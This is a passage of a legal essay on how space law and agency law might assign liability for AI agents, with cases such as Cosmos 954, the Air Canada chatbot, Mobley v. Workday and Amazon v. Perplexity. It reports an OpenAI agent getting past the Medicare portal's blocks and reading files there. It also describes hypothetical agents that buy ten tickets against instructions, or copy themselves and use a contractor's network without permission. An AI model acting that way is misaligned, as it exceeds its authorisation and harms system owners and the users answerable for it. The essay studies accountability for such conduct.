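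The law of the high seas was a better match for space. Ships of all countries may sail there, no state may claim any part, and a ship stays under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. Governments adopted all three rules for space. But a flag state is not generally responsible for what a private ship does, and governments wanted a stronger guarantee for rockets. They also left open whether a company may keep what it mines on the Moon, as a fishing crew may keep what it catches on the high seas.

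The most recent model was the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, in which twelve governments, including the American and Soviet ones, agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes. The drafters of space law copied its ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres, but only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. Both superpowers wanted military satellites, so they banned only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit around the Earth. The Antarctic Treaty had frozen seven countries' existing territorial claims without settling them. No country had yet claimed the Moon, so governments could forbid claims there altogether.

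### The Outer Space Treaty

The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for outer space in December 1963. Governments turned most of it into binding law in the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty.

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to carry on space activities in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter. General international law therefore applies where the space treaties have no rule. For example, the treaty has no article on attacks against satellites, but the Charter's ban on force covers them. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group on AI in space, describes space law as special rules with general international law as the fallback.

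Article VI departs furthest from the general law. It makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The article was a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow companies such as AT&T, whose Telstar satellite was launched in 1962. The compromise allowed private spaceflight on the condition that governments accepted responsibility for it.

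Under Article VI, a victim state does not have to prove effective control or a failure of due diligence. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, and the Federal Communications Commission allocates the radio frequencies that operators use. Both can refuse an operator or impose conditions.

But the treaty does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible for everything a private operator does in space, or only for making sure that the operator complies with the treaty. Most writers favour full responsibility, according to the International Institute of Space Law.

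Responsibility under Article VI still depends on a breach of some obligation. Under Article VII, a state may owe payment for damage even if it has broken no rule. It is liable for damage an object does to another party or its people if it launched the object, had it launched, or provided the territory or facility for the launch. Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, so a satellite, rather like a ship, stays under one country's law wherever it goes.

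### The Liability Convention

Article VII left out most of what a claimant would need to know, such as whether fault mattered and how to bring a claim. Negotiations on a fuller treaty took so long that the UN General Assembly expressed its "deepest dissatisfaction". They produced the Assembly's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which opened for signature in 1972 and is generally known as the Liability Convention.

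The Convention has two standards of liability. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable, so the victim need not prove carelessness. The launching state can avoid liability only to the extent that the claimant, or someone the claimant represents, caused the damage deliberately or by gross negligence. It loses that defence if its own activities broke international law. When one state's space object damages another's in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. A common justification for the difference is that people on the ground did not choose the risk and can do nothing to avoid it, whereas satellite operators have accepted the dangers of orbit.

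Several countries can be launching states of the same object. If a French company paid an Indian agency to launch its satellite, France and India would probably both be launching states. They would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from either, and the two countries would then divide the cost. A country remains a launching state even after the owner sells the satellite abroad.

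The Convention defines damage narrowly, as loss of life, personal injury or other impairment of health, and loss of or damage to property. The definition does not include violations of sovereignty, or financial losses without injury or property damage. The launching state must pay enough to restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage.

A government normally has one year to present a claim through diplomatic channels. If a further year of negotiations doesn't settle the claim, either side can demand a three-member commission, with one member chosen by each side and a chair chosen jointly. The commission's award is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. Otherwise they need only consider it in good faith.

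### Cosmos 954

According to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*, states have formally invoked the Convention only once, over Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. The satellite broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across 124,000 square kilometres. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canadian and American teams searched until October and recovered an estimated 0.1 per cent of the power source, according to Health Canada's *COSMOS 954*.

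Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and claimed C$6,041,174.70. The claim left out wages and equipment that Canada would have paid for anyway, as well as the American help. Canada dated the claim 23 January 1979, a day before the one-year limit.

Canada's statement of claim, published with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), relied on both special and general law. Canada invoked absolute liability under the Convention, arguing that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this counted as damage to property. It also argued that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty simply by entering, and that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law.

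In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the satellite. It had acknowledged that debris found in Canada was its own, but the settlement contains no admission of liability and does not mention the Convention. Nobody can tell from its text which of Canada's arguments, if any, persuaded Moscow. The case shows that a superpower paid a neighbour for an accident without proof of fault, but it is a weak precedent for what the Convention means.

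Schwartz and Berlin examined how Canada would have done before a claims commission and thought its claim for mere entry was extremely weak. The Trail Smelter tribunal had held Canada liable for fumes that damaged crops in Washington State, but it had required serious injury, so its ruling did not support a claim by a state that had suffered only an intrusion. During the drafting of the Convention, the Soviet delegate had said that the treaty should not allow token damages for such intrusions, and the Americans had agreed.

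Schwartz and Berlin also thought that Canada could not use general law to avoid the Convention's limits. Governments had spent years negotiating a detailed compromise, which would have little point if a claimant could return to the vaguer general rules whenever it wanted more. This view is a problem for anyone who regards general law as a minimum level of protection. Article III keeps general law in force for matters that the space treaties do not cover, but on matters they do cover, a victim can end up with less than general law might have provided.

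Schwartz and Berlin sided with Canada on the clean-up costs. They argued that property is damaged when it becomes less useful for the purposes its owner had in mind. They imagined two neighbouring countries, Chelm and Largovia. Chelm's army strays across the border while practising with landmines and cannot say where it laid them. Nobody can safely use the area until Largovia has searched all of it. In their view the whole area is therefore damaged, and Chelm should pay for the search even if there turn out to be no mines.

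The Soviet Union's reply to Canada referred to an "unintentional emergency landing". This may have been a counter-analogy, meant to recall the rule that a ship in distress can enter a foreign port. Schwartz and Berlin rejected the comparison because the rule exists to save people and valuable property. The Soviet authorities had hoped that the satellite would burn up, and nobody wanted the debris.

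A year after Cosmos 954, pieces of the American space station Skylab fell on Australia. A NASA lawyer promised that the United States would pay for any damage, and that a claimant would only have to prove that Skylab had caused it. Nobody reported damage, and Australia made no claim. Governments have mostly put up with harmless intrusions from space. Before Skylab, people had found debris on foreign territory at least 45 times, according to a newspaper report that Schwartz and Berlin cite.

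### Collisions and near misses in orbit

On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, and Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military one, collided about 790 kilometres above Siberia. They produced roughly 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Because the collision happened in orbit, a claimant would have had to prove fault.

Either side could have argued that the other was at fault. Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit, but no treaty required it to remove one. Only Iridium's satellite could have moved out of the way, but the company received many warnings of possible close passes and had no legal duty to act on each one. Russia was also a launching state of both satellites, because a Russian rocket had launched Iridium 33 from Kazakhstan. Neither government brought a claim, and the meaning of fault in orbit remains untested.

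In the spring of 2021, a SpaceX Starlink satellite and one belonging to its rival OneWeb were on course to pass very close to each other. Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, describes the approach as dangerous and notes that automated systems at both companies detected it. OneWeb said that SpaceX had switched off its automatic avoidance system so that OneWeb could move its own satellite. SpaceX told the American regulator that there had been no near miss. If OneWeb's account is right, people had to intervene because neither company could rely on what the other's software would do.

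There was no damage, so the Liability Convention did not apply. The relevant rule was Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a state to consult others before an activity that it has reason to believe would cause them potentially harmful interference. Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, argues that the rule depends on decisions being made at human speed. Starlink satellites made tens of thousands of automatic avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024, and diplomats cannot consult about each one. Ormsbee wants automated systems to consult one another instantly. Governments could perhaps satisfy Article IX by agreeing in advance on how the systems should behave, but they have not done so.

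China's space station had to move twice in 2021 to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. China complained to the UN Secretary-General, citing Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to hold the United States responsible for SpaceX. The United States replied that the risk of collision had been too low to require an emergency warning. Under Article VI, China did not have to show that an American official had directed the satellites. This exchange is better evidence for special rules than Cosmos 954, which belonged to the Soviet state and would have been attributable to it without a special rule.

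### What the treaties left unsettled

Article II forbids states to appropriate any part of outer space by claims of sovereignty, occupation or "any other means". Whether this also stops a company from extracting and selling minerals is disputed. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Brazil have passed laws that permit private extraction. When the International Institute of Space Law reported in 2024, 43 states had signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles under which extraction is not inherently appropriation. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but no major space power has joined it. Governments have concluded no UN space treaty since and have gone back to interpreting an old one, though special rules were meant to make that unnecessary.

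Debris was a smaller problem in 1967, and the Outer Space Treaty has no article on it. The UN issued guidelines for limiting it in 2007, but operators don't have to follow them. If a fragment hits a government's satellite, that government must find out whose fragment it was and then prove fault, perhaps decades after the launch. The present rules also leave unclear how far liability extends when debris from one collision causes another. Ormsbee wants states to pay for this follow-on damage as well.

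Fault is even harder to establish when software steers a satellite. Suppose an automatic avoidance system misreads its sensors and moves one satellite into the path of another. Liability under the Convention depends on whether the launching state, or "persons for whom it is responsible", were at fault. Because the software is not a person, a claimant would have to find fault in how people designed, tested or deployed the system, and the company that built it would hold most of the evidence.

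The International Institute of Space Law's report gives two views of AI failures. One is that they are like any other software defect, and existing product liability rules can deal with them. The other is that a system that changes its behaviour as it learns may need new rules or special insurance. Ormsbee suggests a "reasonable person" standard for reckless use of new autonomous systems. This would direct attention to the decision to deploy a system, which is easier to judge than a manoeuvre that took a fraction of a second.

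More than one state may also be involved. The report describes a hypothetical satellite that one state operates using AI software from a second, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. The group's members could not agree on which state should supervise it. One member thought the software developer's state could be responsible, since only that state may be able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others preferred the state that operates and controls the satellite.

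### The proposal to treat hackers like satellites

In the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, proposes applying the logic of Article VI to computer networks. A state would be internationally responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from its territory, whether by officials or private individuals. Governments could no longer disown hackers they tolerate or quietly encourage. White thinks lawyers would also no longer need to argue over due diligence.

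White would ask whether the state had authorised or supervised the activity, or made real efforts to prevent it. If real efforts are a defence, the proposal comes close to the due diligence rule it is supposed to replace. Otherwise, a state would be responsible for any private individual's cyber activity, and few governments would agree to that.

Launches are also easier to supervise than cyber operations. A launch is expensive and visible, and only a few hundred happen each year, so a government can license each one. To supervise hacking in the same way, a government would have to watch what everyone on its territory does with a computer, and some governments would welcome a legal duty to do that. Hackers also often work through hijacked machines in other countries, so an attack may appear to come from a state that had nothing to do with it. White concedes that even in space law, the Woomera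 Manual, an expert study of the law on military space activities, is more cautious about state responsibility for private operators.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI agents. Only a few companies build the most capable agents, and these companies need large data centres and are known to governments. A state could license them without monitoring the whole population. But this would not cover open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Even a single company's agents may be too numerous to supervise the way states supervise rocket launches. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age reported, and by then almost two months had passed.

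### The Medicare portal under space law

If the United States and Australia had a treaty that treated AI agents as space objects, it would need to settle expressly whether a space object can be intangible, because lawyers already disagree about that. The rest of Article VI would be fairly easy to apply. OpenAI is an American company and was the agent's developer, operator and user, so there would be no dispute over which state should supervise. Australia could take its complaint to the United States without showing that any official had directed the agent.

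Australia would still need to show that the United States had breached an obligation. The simplest argument would be that the United States had failed in its own duty to authorise and supervise, since it has no equivalent of a launch licence for running an AI agent. Australia could also argue that the agent's entry violated Australian sovereignty. Because OpenAI's conduct would be attributed to the United States, that argument would depend on the same dispute over sovereignty as if an American government agency had sent the agent.

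Liability rules would govern a claim for money. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects* has bound Australia since January 1975, and the United States is also a party. The server was presumably on the ground, which points to absolute liability. But a portal connected to the internet is in some ways more like a satellite than a farmhouse, because its owner has joined a shared network with known dangers and can take precautions. If the drafters of an AI treaty accepted that comparison, Australia would have to prove fault.

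Both standards require damage, and Australia's claim would probably fail for lack of it. The agent read files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had deleted anything. According to Xinhua, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the system had not been compromised. Nobody was hurt, and copying a file leaves the original in place. The test file did not make the server any less useful, though a lawyer could argue that it altered government property.

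The landmine example supports a better argument. When Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned that an AI agent had been inside, it could not be sure what the agent had done. Its staff had to confirm the weakness and investigate, and analysts worked overnight. If property counts as damaged for as long as its owner cannot safely rely on it, Australia might recover the cost of checking the server, even though the checks found little. It would have until September 2027 to claim, a year after it learned of the intrusion.

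The amount would be small. If Australia followed Canada's example, it would leave out the salaries of staff it employs anyway. It could not easily charge for repairing the weakness either, because compensation restores the victim to its earlier condition, and the weakness was already there. The comparison with Canada can also be challenged, because unknown radioactive fragments can kill people and unknown changes to a statistics server are unlikely to. Without the checking costs, the portal incident looks more like Skylab, which was unwelcome but did no damage. *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that OpenAI has apologised and promised to set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, but the Convention provides only for compensation.

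A treaty for AI agents would therefore need its own definition of damage that covers unauthorised access, altered data and the cost of investigating. If its drafters copied the space definition, Australia could hold the United States responsible for the agent and still recover almost nothing. Hugging Face would get no help, because the Liability Convention does not apply to damage that a launching state's object does to that state's own nationals.

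## The view that AI agents fit the law of agency

In the Outer Space Treaty, governments negotiated a rule that makes a state responsible for a private company's satellite. Domestic law has a much older rule of this kind for people. Under the law of agency, someone who sends another person to do business for them has to honour the deals that person makes, and often has to pay for the harm that person causes. Some lawyers think courts could apply the same rules to AI agents without new legislation.

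Most American agency law comes from judges' decisions. The standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Other common law countries, such as England and Australia, have broadly similar rules.

### How agency law works

Under the Restatement's definition, agency begins when the principal agrees that the legal agent "shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the legal agent agrees to do so. Neither has to sign anything or use the word "agent". Control means that the principal has the right to give instructions, assess the work and end the relationship, even if the principal rarely checks what the legal agent is doing.

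A legal agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants at the time they act. This includes implied authority, because no instruction covers everything. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, so the boss must cover the cost. That authority would probably not extend to chartering a plane.

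Apparent authority protects third parties, who cannot hear what a principal says in private. It exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. If a shop owner puts a man behind the counter, the owner must honour his ordinary sales, even after privately telling him to sell nothing that day. The man cannot create apparent authority just by saying he is authorised.

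A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then counts as authorised from the start. A principal can ratify by conduct, for example by keeping goods the agent bought, but must know the important facts. The principal must also ratify the whole transaction, so they can't keep the profitable half of a contract and reject the rest.

Legal agents owe their principals loyalty and care. Loyalty bars them from taking secret commissions, competing with the principal or using the principal's confidential information for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to show the competence that is normal for legal agents in similar work, and those with special skills must show more. Legal agents must also pass on facts that the principal would want to know.

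Legal agents can also owe money to third parties. A legal agent who acts without authority normally has to compensate a third party who relied on that supposed authority. A legal agent who conceals the principal's existence becomes a party to the contract because, as Desai and Riedl explain, the third party could assess only the legal agent's ability to pay.

A principal is liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or negligence, if it authorised or ratified the wrong, or was careless in choosing or supervising the legal agent. Employers have a wider, vicarious liability for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer had forbidden the conduct. An employee who pursues an independent purpose is outside that scope, which an English judge in 1834 called going on "a frolic of his own". Principals are generally not vicariously liable for the torts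 of independent contractors, because they do not control how contractors work.

### The case for extension

The Restatement's drafters considered computers and decided not to extend the law of agency to them. They wrote that a program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and that programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that this settles the matter, because the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology improves. The drafters also cited only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship on the other side.

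That article described software as a machine that simply responds to its programming, which was fair for most software in 2006. An AI agent asked to plan a holiday chooses the flights, the hotels and the order in which to book them. Agency law was made for people with this kind of discretion. The Restatement's drafters observed that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Matthew Scherer, one of the writers whom Kolt cites, adds that the law already deals with legal agents who act directly against their instructions.

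Another argument for applying agency law to AI agents is fairness. A company that replaces its sales staff with AI agents still gets the sales, so it would be odd if the change reduced its duties to customers. The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have argued that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. Customers also can't read the instructions a company gives its software, just as they can't overhear a manager talking to a sales representative. The rules on apparent authority would protect them in both cases.

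Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a 2011 book on the subject, think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Under their approach, a court could treat a vending machine as a tool and an AI agent that negotiates for a week as a legal agent.

### Two looser uses of agency law

The two most detailed recent articles borrow from agency law without asking courts to apply it directly. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens" to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work. In one example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't specify which website to use, which customers to approach or how to advertise. A human legal agent would have to infer what the principal reasonably wanted, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about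 their users' goals, which would make them more likely to ask too.

Delegation raises a similar problem. A legal agent may normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. An AI agent can start other AI agents or hire a person online to do part of a task. The user may not know these helpers exist, and it is unclear whether the helpers should report to the user or to the AI agent that engaged them.

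Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work well on AI. Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money, but AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. A developer could build in a desire for money, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. People are too slow to monitor software that acts so quickly and at such scale, and AI systems used to monitor it can fail in the same ways. Kolt therefore wants identifiers for AI agents, logs of what they do and better access for outside auditors. Kolt also thinks liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it.

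Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". They look for engineering that meets that specification. Much of this engineering already exists in online shopping, where programs deal with each other through application programming interfaces, or APIs. An API accepts only certain requests in a fixed format. A shop's API might require a product number, an address and valid payment details before it takes an order, and the bank then makes its own checks.

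They imagine a user called Marla who asks an AI agent for the best phonograph under $500. It finds one for $399 and asks Marla before buying it. Marla's bank sends an alert for any payment above $250, and Marla can later dispute the charge and get the money back (a chargeback). Developers can also build software that has to report what it has done, whereas a human agent can keep quiet.

Desai and Riedl find that the standard engineering theory of software agents has no place for third parties and no equivalent of the duty of loyalty. They want developers to use that duty when training AI agents. They also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and for testing controls designed for humans on AI agents.

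The argument that AI agents fit the law of agency is persuasive for ordinary purchases, where the seller and the bank want the transaction to work and can usually reverse it. It is weaker when an AI agent does something the other side has not agreed to, as when OpenAI's agent got past the Medicare portal's blocks. Such actions may also be impossible to reverse, since nobody can undo the reading of a file.

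### The case against

The most basic objection is that agency requires the agent's consent, which software cannot give. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law therefore cannot explain the relationship between a user and an AI agent. A supporter of extension might reply that the consent requirement mainly protects people from being forced into a legal agent's duties, and software needs no such protection. A court could drop the requirement and keep the other rules. But a court that only wants to hold users to what their software does can treat the software as a tool rather than a legal agent.

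AI agents also own nothing, and nobody can sue them. This is less of a problem when a principal can be made to pay. The common law has long allowed children to act as legal agents, although a child usually has little money and can escape most of their own contracts. But if the principal is not responsible for an act, the third party is left with a claim against the legal agent, which is worthless if that agent is software.

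Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, made a related objection in his 2021 book *We, the Robots?*. As Kolt quotes it, agency "ceases to be useful at precisely the point where" the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's actual or apparent authority, so the further an AI agent strays from its instructions, the more easily its user can disown what it did, leaving no one else to hold responsible.

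This is the reverse of Chopra and White's sliding scale, and for the hardest cases Chesterman has the better argument. Autonomy makes an AI agent behave more like a human legal agent, but it also makes unauthorised acts more likely, and for those acts agency law needs someone besides the user who can be sued. Apparent authority helps a seller who relied on something the user did, but not the owner of a hacked website, who never relied on anyone. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, adds that if liability for torts depends on control, operators have a reason to control their AI agents less.

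Agency law also assumes that people can tell whom a legal agent works for. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that an AI agent acts for its user in name, but that its developer, a "shadow principal", has a persistent and largely hidden influence on what it does. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer instructs it, unseen by the user, to favour retailers who share their revenue with the developer.

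A person who bought goods on someone else's behalf and took hidden commissions from retailers would breach the duty of loyalty and normally have to hand over the money. In the shopping example, the AI agent receives nothing and owes nothing. The developer receives the money but is probably not the user's legal agent under ordinary agency law. The Restatement allows several "coprincipals" to appoint one legal agent for the same transaction. This suits two business partners who hire a broker together, but it fits poorly when one supposed coprincipal does not know what the other has told the agent.

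Lee wants to adapt agency law to AI agents instead of abandoning it. According to The Regulatory Review, Lee would rework existing duties, such as loyalty, to account for shadow principals. If developers owed users some form of loyalty, the hidden commissions would clearly breach it. Other cases would be harder, because a developer also overrides its users when it trains an AI agent to refuse illegal requests, and nobody would want to call that disloyal. A court or legislature would have to decide which kinds of influence a developer may keep and which of those it must disclose.

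### What contract law does without legal agents

Lawmakers dealt with contracts made by software before today's AI agents existed. The American model is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that a person uses to start or answer a transaction without reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a tool rather than a legal agent. The drafters explained in their commentary that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results.

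The E-SIGN Act, a federal law passed in 2000, also provides that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Congress did not set out a test for attribution, so courts have to take one from other law.

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree in advance who is treated as having taken an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the model law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. One party cannot rely on an action of the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should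 have known, that it was unexpected.

### One flight, ten tickets

Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to buy one seat on a flight to Chicago. The AI agent has access to the traveller's airline account and a saved credit card, and it buys ten seats at $200 each. The traveller wants to pay for only one.

If a court treated the AI agent as a legal agent, it would begin with actual authority. The instruction clearly covered one seat. If the airline's website had shown an error after the first payment, a human assistant might reasonably have tried again, so a second seat might fall within implied authority. No assistant could reasonably have believed that the traveller wanted ten. (The test also depends on what the legal agent in fact believed, which is awkward if software has no beliefs.)

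To recover the other nine fares through apparent authority, the airline would have to point to something the traveller did. The traveller had given the software a password and a credit card, which suggests authority to buy tickets. The airline could reasonably have thought the purchase was genuine if the seats were in ten different names on a company's account, but it should have suspected a mistake if all ten were in the traveller's name. If the airline thought it was dealing with the traveller directly, a court would probably use the ordinary contract rule, which holds people to what they reasonably appear to have agreed to.

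Ratification would depend on what the traveller did next. Cancelling nine seats as soon as the confirmations arrived would not ratify the purchase. Offering the spare seats to colleagues probably would, and leaving the tickets alone for weeks after noticing them might too. If the AI agent had made ten separate bookings, the traveller could keep one and reject the others, but a single booking for ten seats would be harder to split.

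If all three doctrines failed, the airline could have claimed its loss on the nine seats from a human assistant, but not from the AI agent. It might try to sue the developer for negligence or for supplying a defective product, but those claims would not rest on agency law.

Under the electronic transactions laws, the court would start by presuming that the traveller has to pay for all ten tickets, because the traveller's tool bought them. The uniform act lets individuals escape some errors they make when dealing with another party's program, for example if they type "10" instead of "1" and the website gives them no chance to correct it. It is doubtful whether this covers an error by the traveller's own software. But under the general law of mistake, the traveller could probably cancel if the airline had reason to know of the error, and the UNCITRAL model law has a similar test. Under either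 approach, the court would therefore consider whether the airline should have noticed something odd. But agency law requires the airline to establish authority, whereas the tool approach requires the traveller to find a ground for cancelling.

In practice the traveller might not need to go to court. If a customer books at least a week before departure, US rules generally require airlines to hold the reservation or allow free cancellation for 24 hours. Regulators introduced this protection for human customers, and it works just as well when software makes the mistake.

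### What courts and tribunals have decided

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and the tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

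The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. In February 2024 it held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. Air Canada accepted the ruling. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the airline would probably have lost under agency law as well. It had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers, who could reasonably believe that it had authority to explain the fares.

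*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law to a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday for discrimination. American employment discrimination laws cover employers and their "agents", and Workday argued that it was neither an employer nor an agent.

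In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent. According to Mobley, the employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin declined to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, because doing so could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

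The judge treated the company, Workday, as the legal agent, not its program. This avoids most of the objections to extension, because Workday can consent to a contract, has assets and can appear in court. Lee regards developers as hidden principals, whereas the judge treated a developer as the legal agent of its customers. A court could use the same approach for other businesses that hand over a whole function to an AI company. It would be less useful for a traveller with an AI agent on a laptop, who has bought a product and may not have delegated anything to the firm that made it.

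The third case tested whether a customer's permission is enough to let an AI agent into the customer's account. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional AI assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. On that reasoning, the customers' permission was not enough.

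Under agency law, Perplexity could reasonably have replied that people can generally do through a legal agent what they may do themselves. But the rule has exceptions for personal permissions. A dinner guest, for example, can't send a representative instead. Amazon had also made clear that it did not want Perplexity's agent.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026 without deciding between these arguments. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They therefore had to decide who had used the tool to access Amazon's computers, and concluded that it was the customer. The California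 claim failed for the same reason.

The technical details mattered to this conclusion. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. If an AI agent ran entirely on its developer's servers, those servers would contact the website, and the developer would have a harder case.

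The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using AI agents. But they limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in these laws, and expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case goes back to the lower court.

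If the customer is the one who accesses the website, the customer may also be responsible for that access. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who sends in an AI agent against those terms might be breaking a contract. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling in McCarthy's article, thinks it also gives courts a reason to look more closely at what AI companies do for their users. If a company does enough, a court might treat it as the one accessing the site, though how much is enough is undefined.

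Congress could settle some of this by statute. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would require consumer AI agents to act under documented authorisation that is limited in scope and revocable by the user, according to The Regulatory Review. It would also require the agents' makers to keep records of what the agents do. The bill would adopt something close to actual authority without making the software a legal agent.

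OpenAI was itself the user in the Medicare intrusion, so there is no separate customer to blame. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI would therefore be the person using the tool. A prosecutor would still have to prove that OpenAI entered the portal intentionally, although nobody at the company had chosen the portal as a target.

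## The view that AI agents should owe legal duties themselves

Existing law, special rules and agency law all hold somebody else responsible for what an AI agent does. In the Medicare case, that is OpenAI or the United States, depending on the claim. Some lawyers expect this approach to fail more often as AI agents spread, because a victim may be unable to find the person or company behind an AI agent, or may find one that took every reasonable precaution. They want the law to impose duties on the AI agent itself, and some would also let it hold property.

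In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. Without further input from the householder, the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives and explains that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

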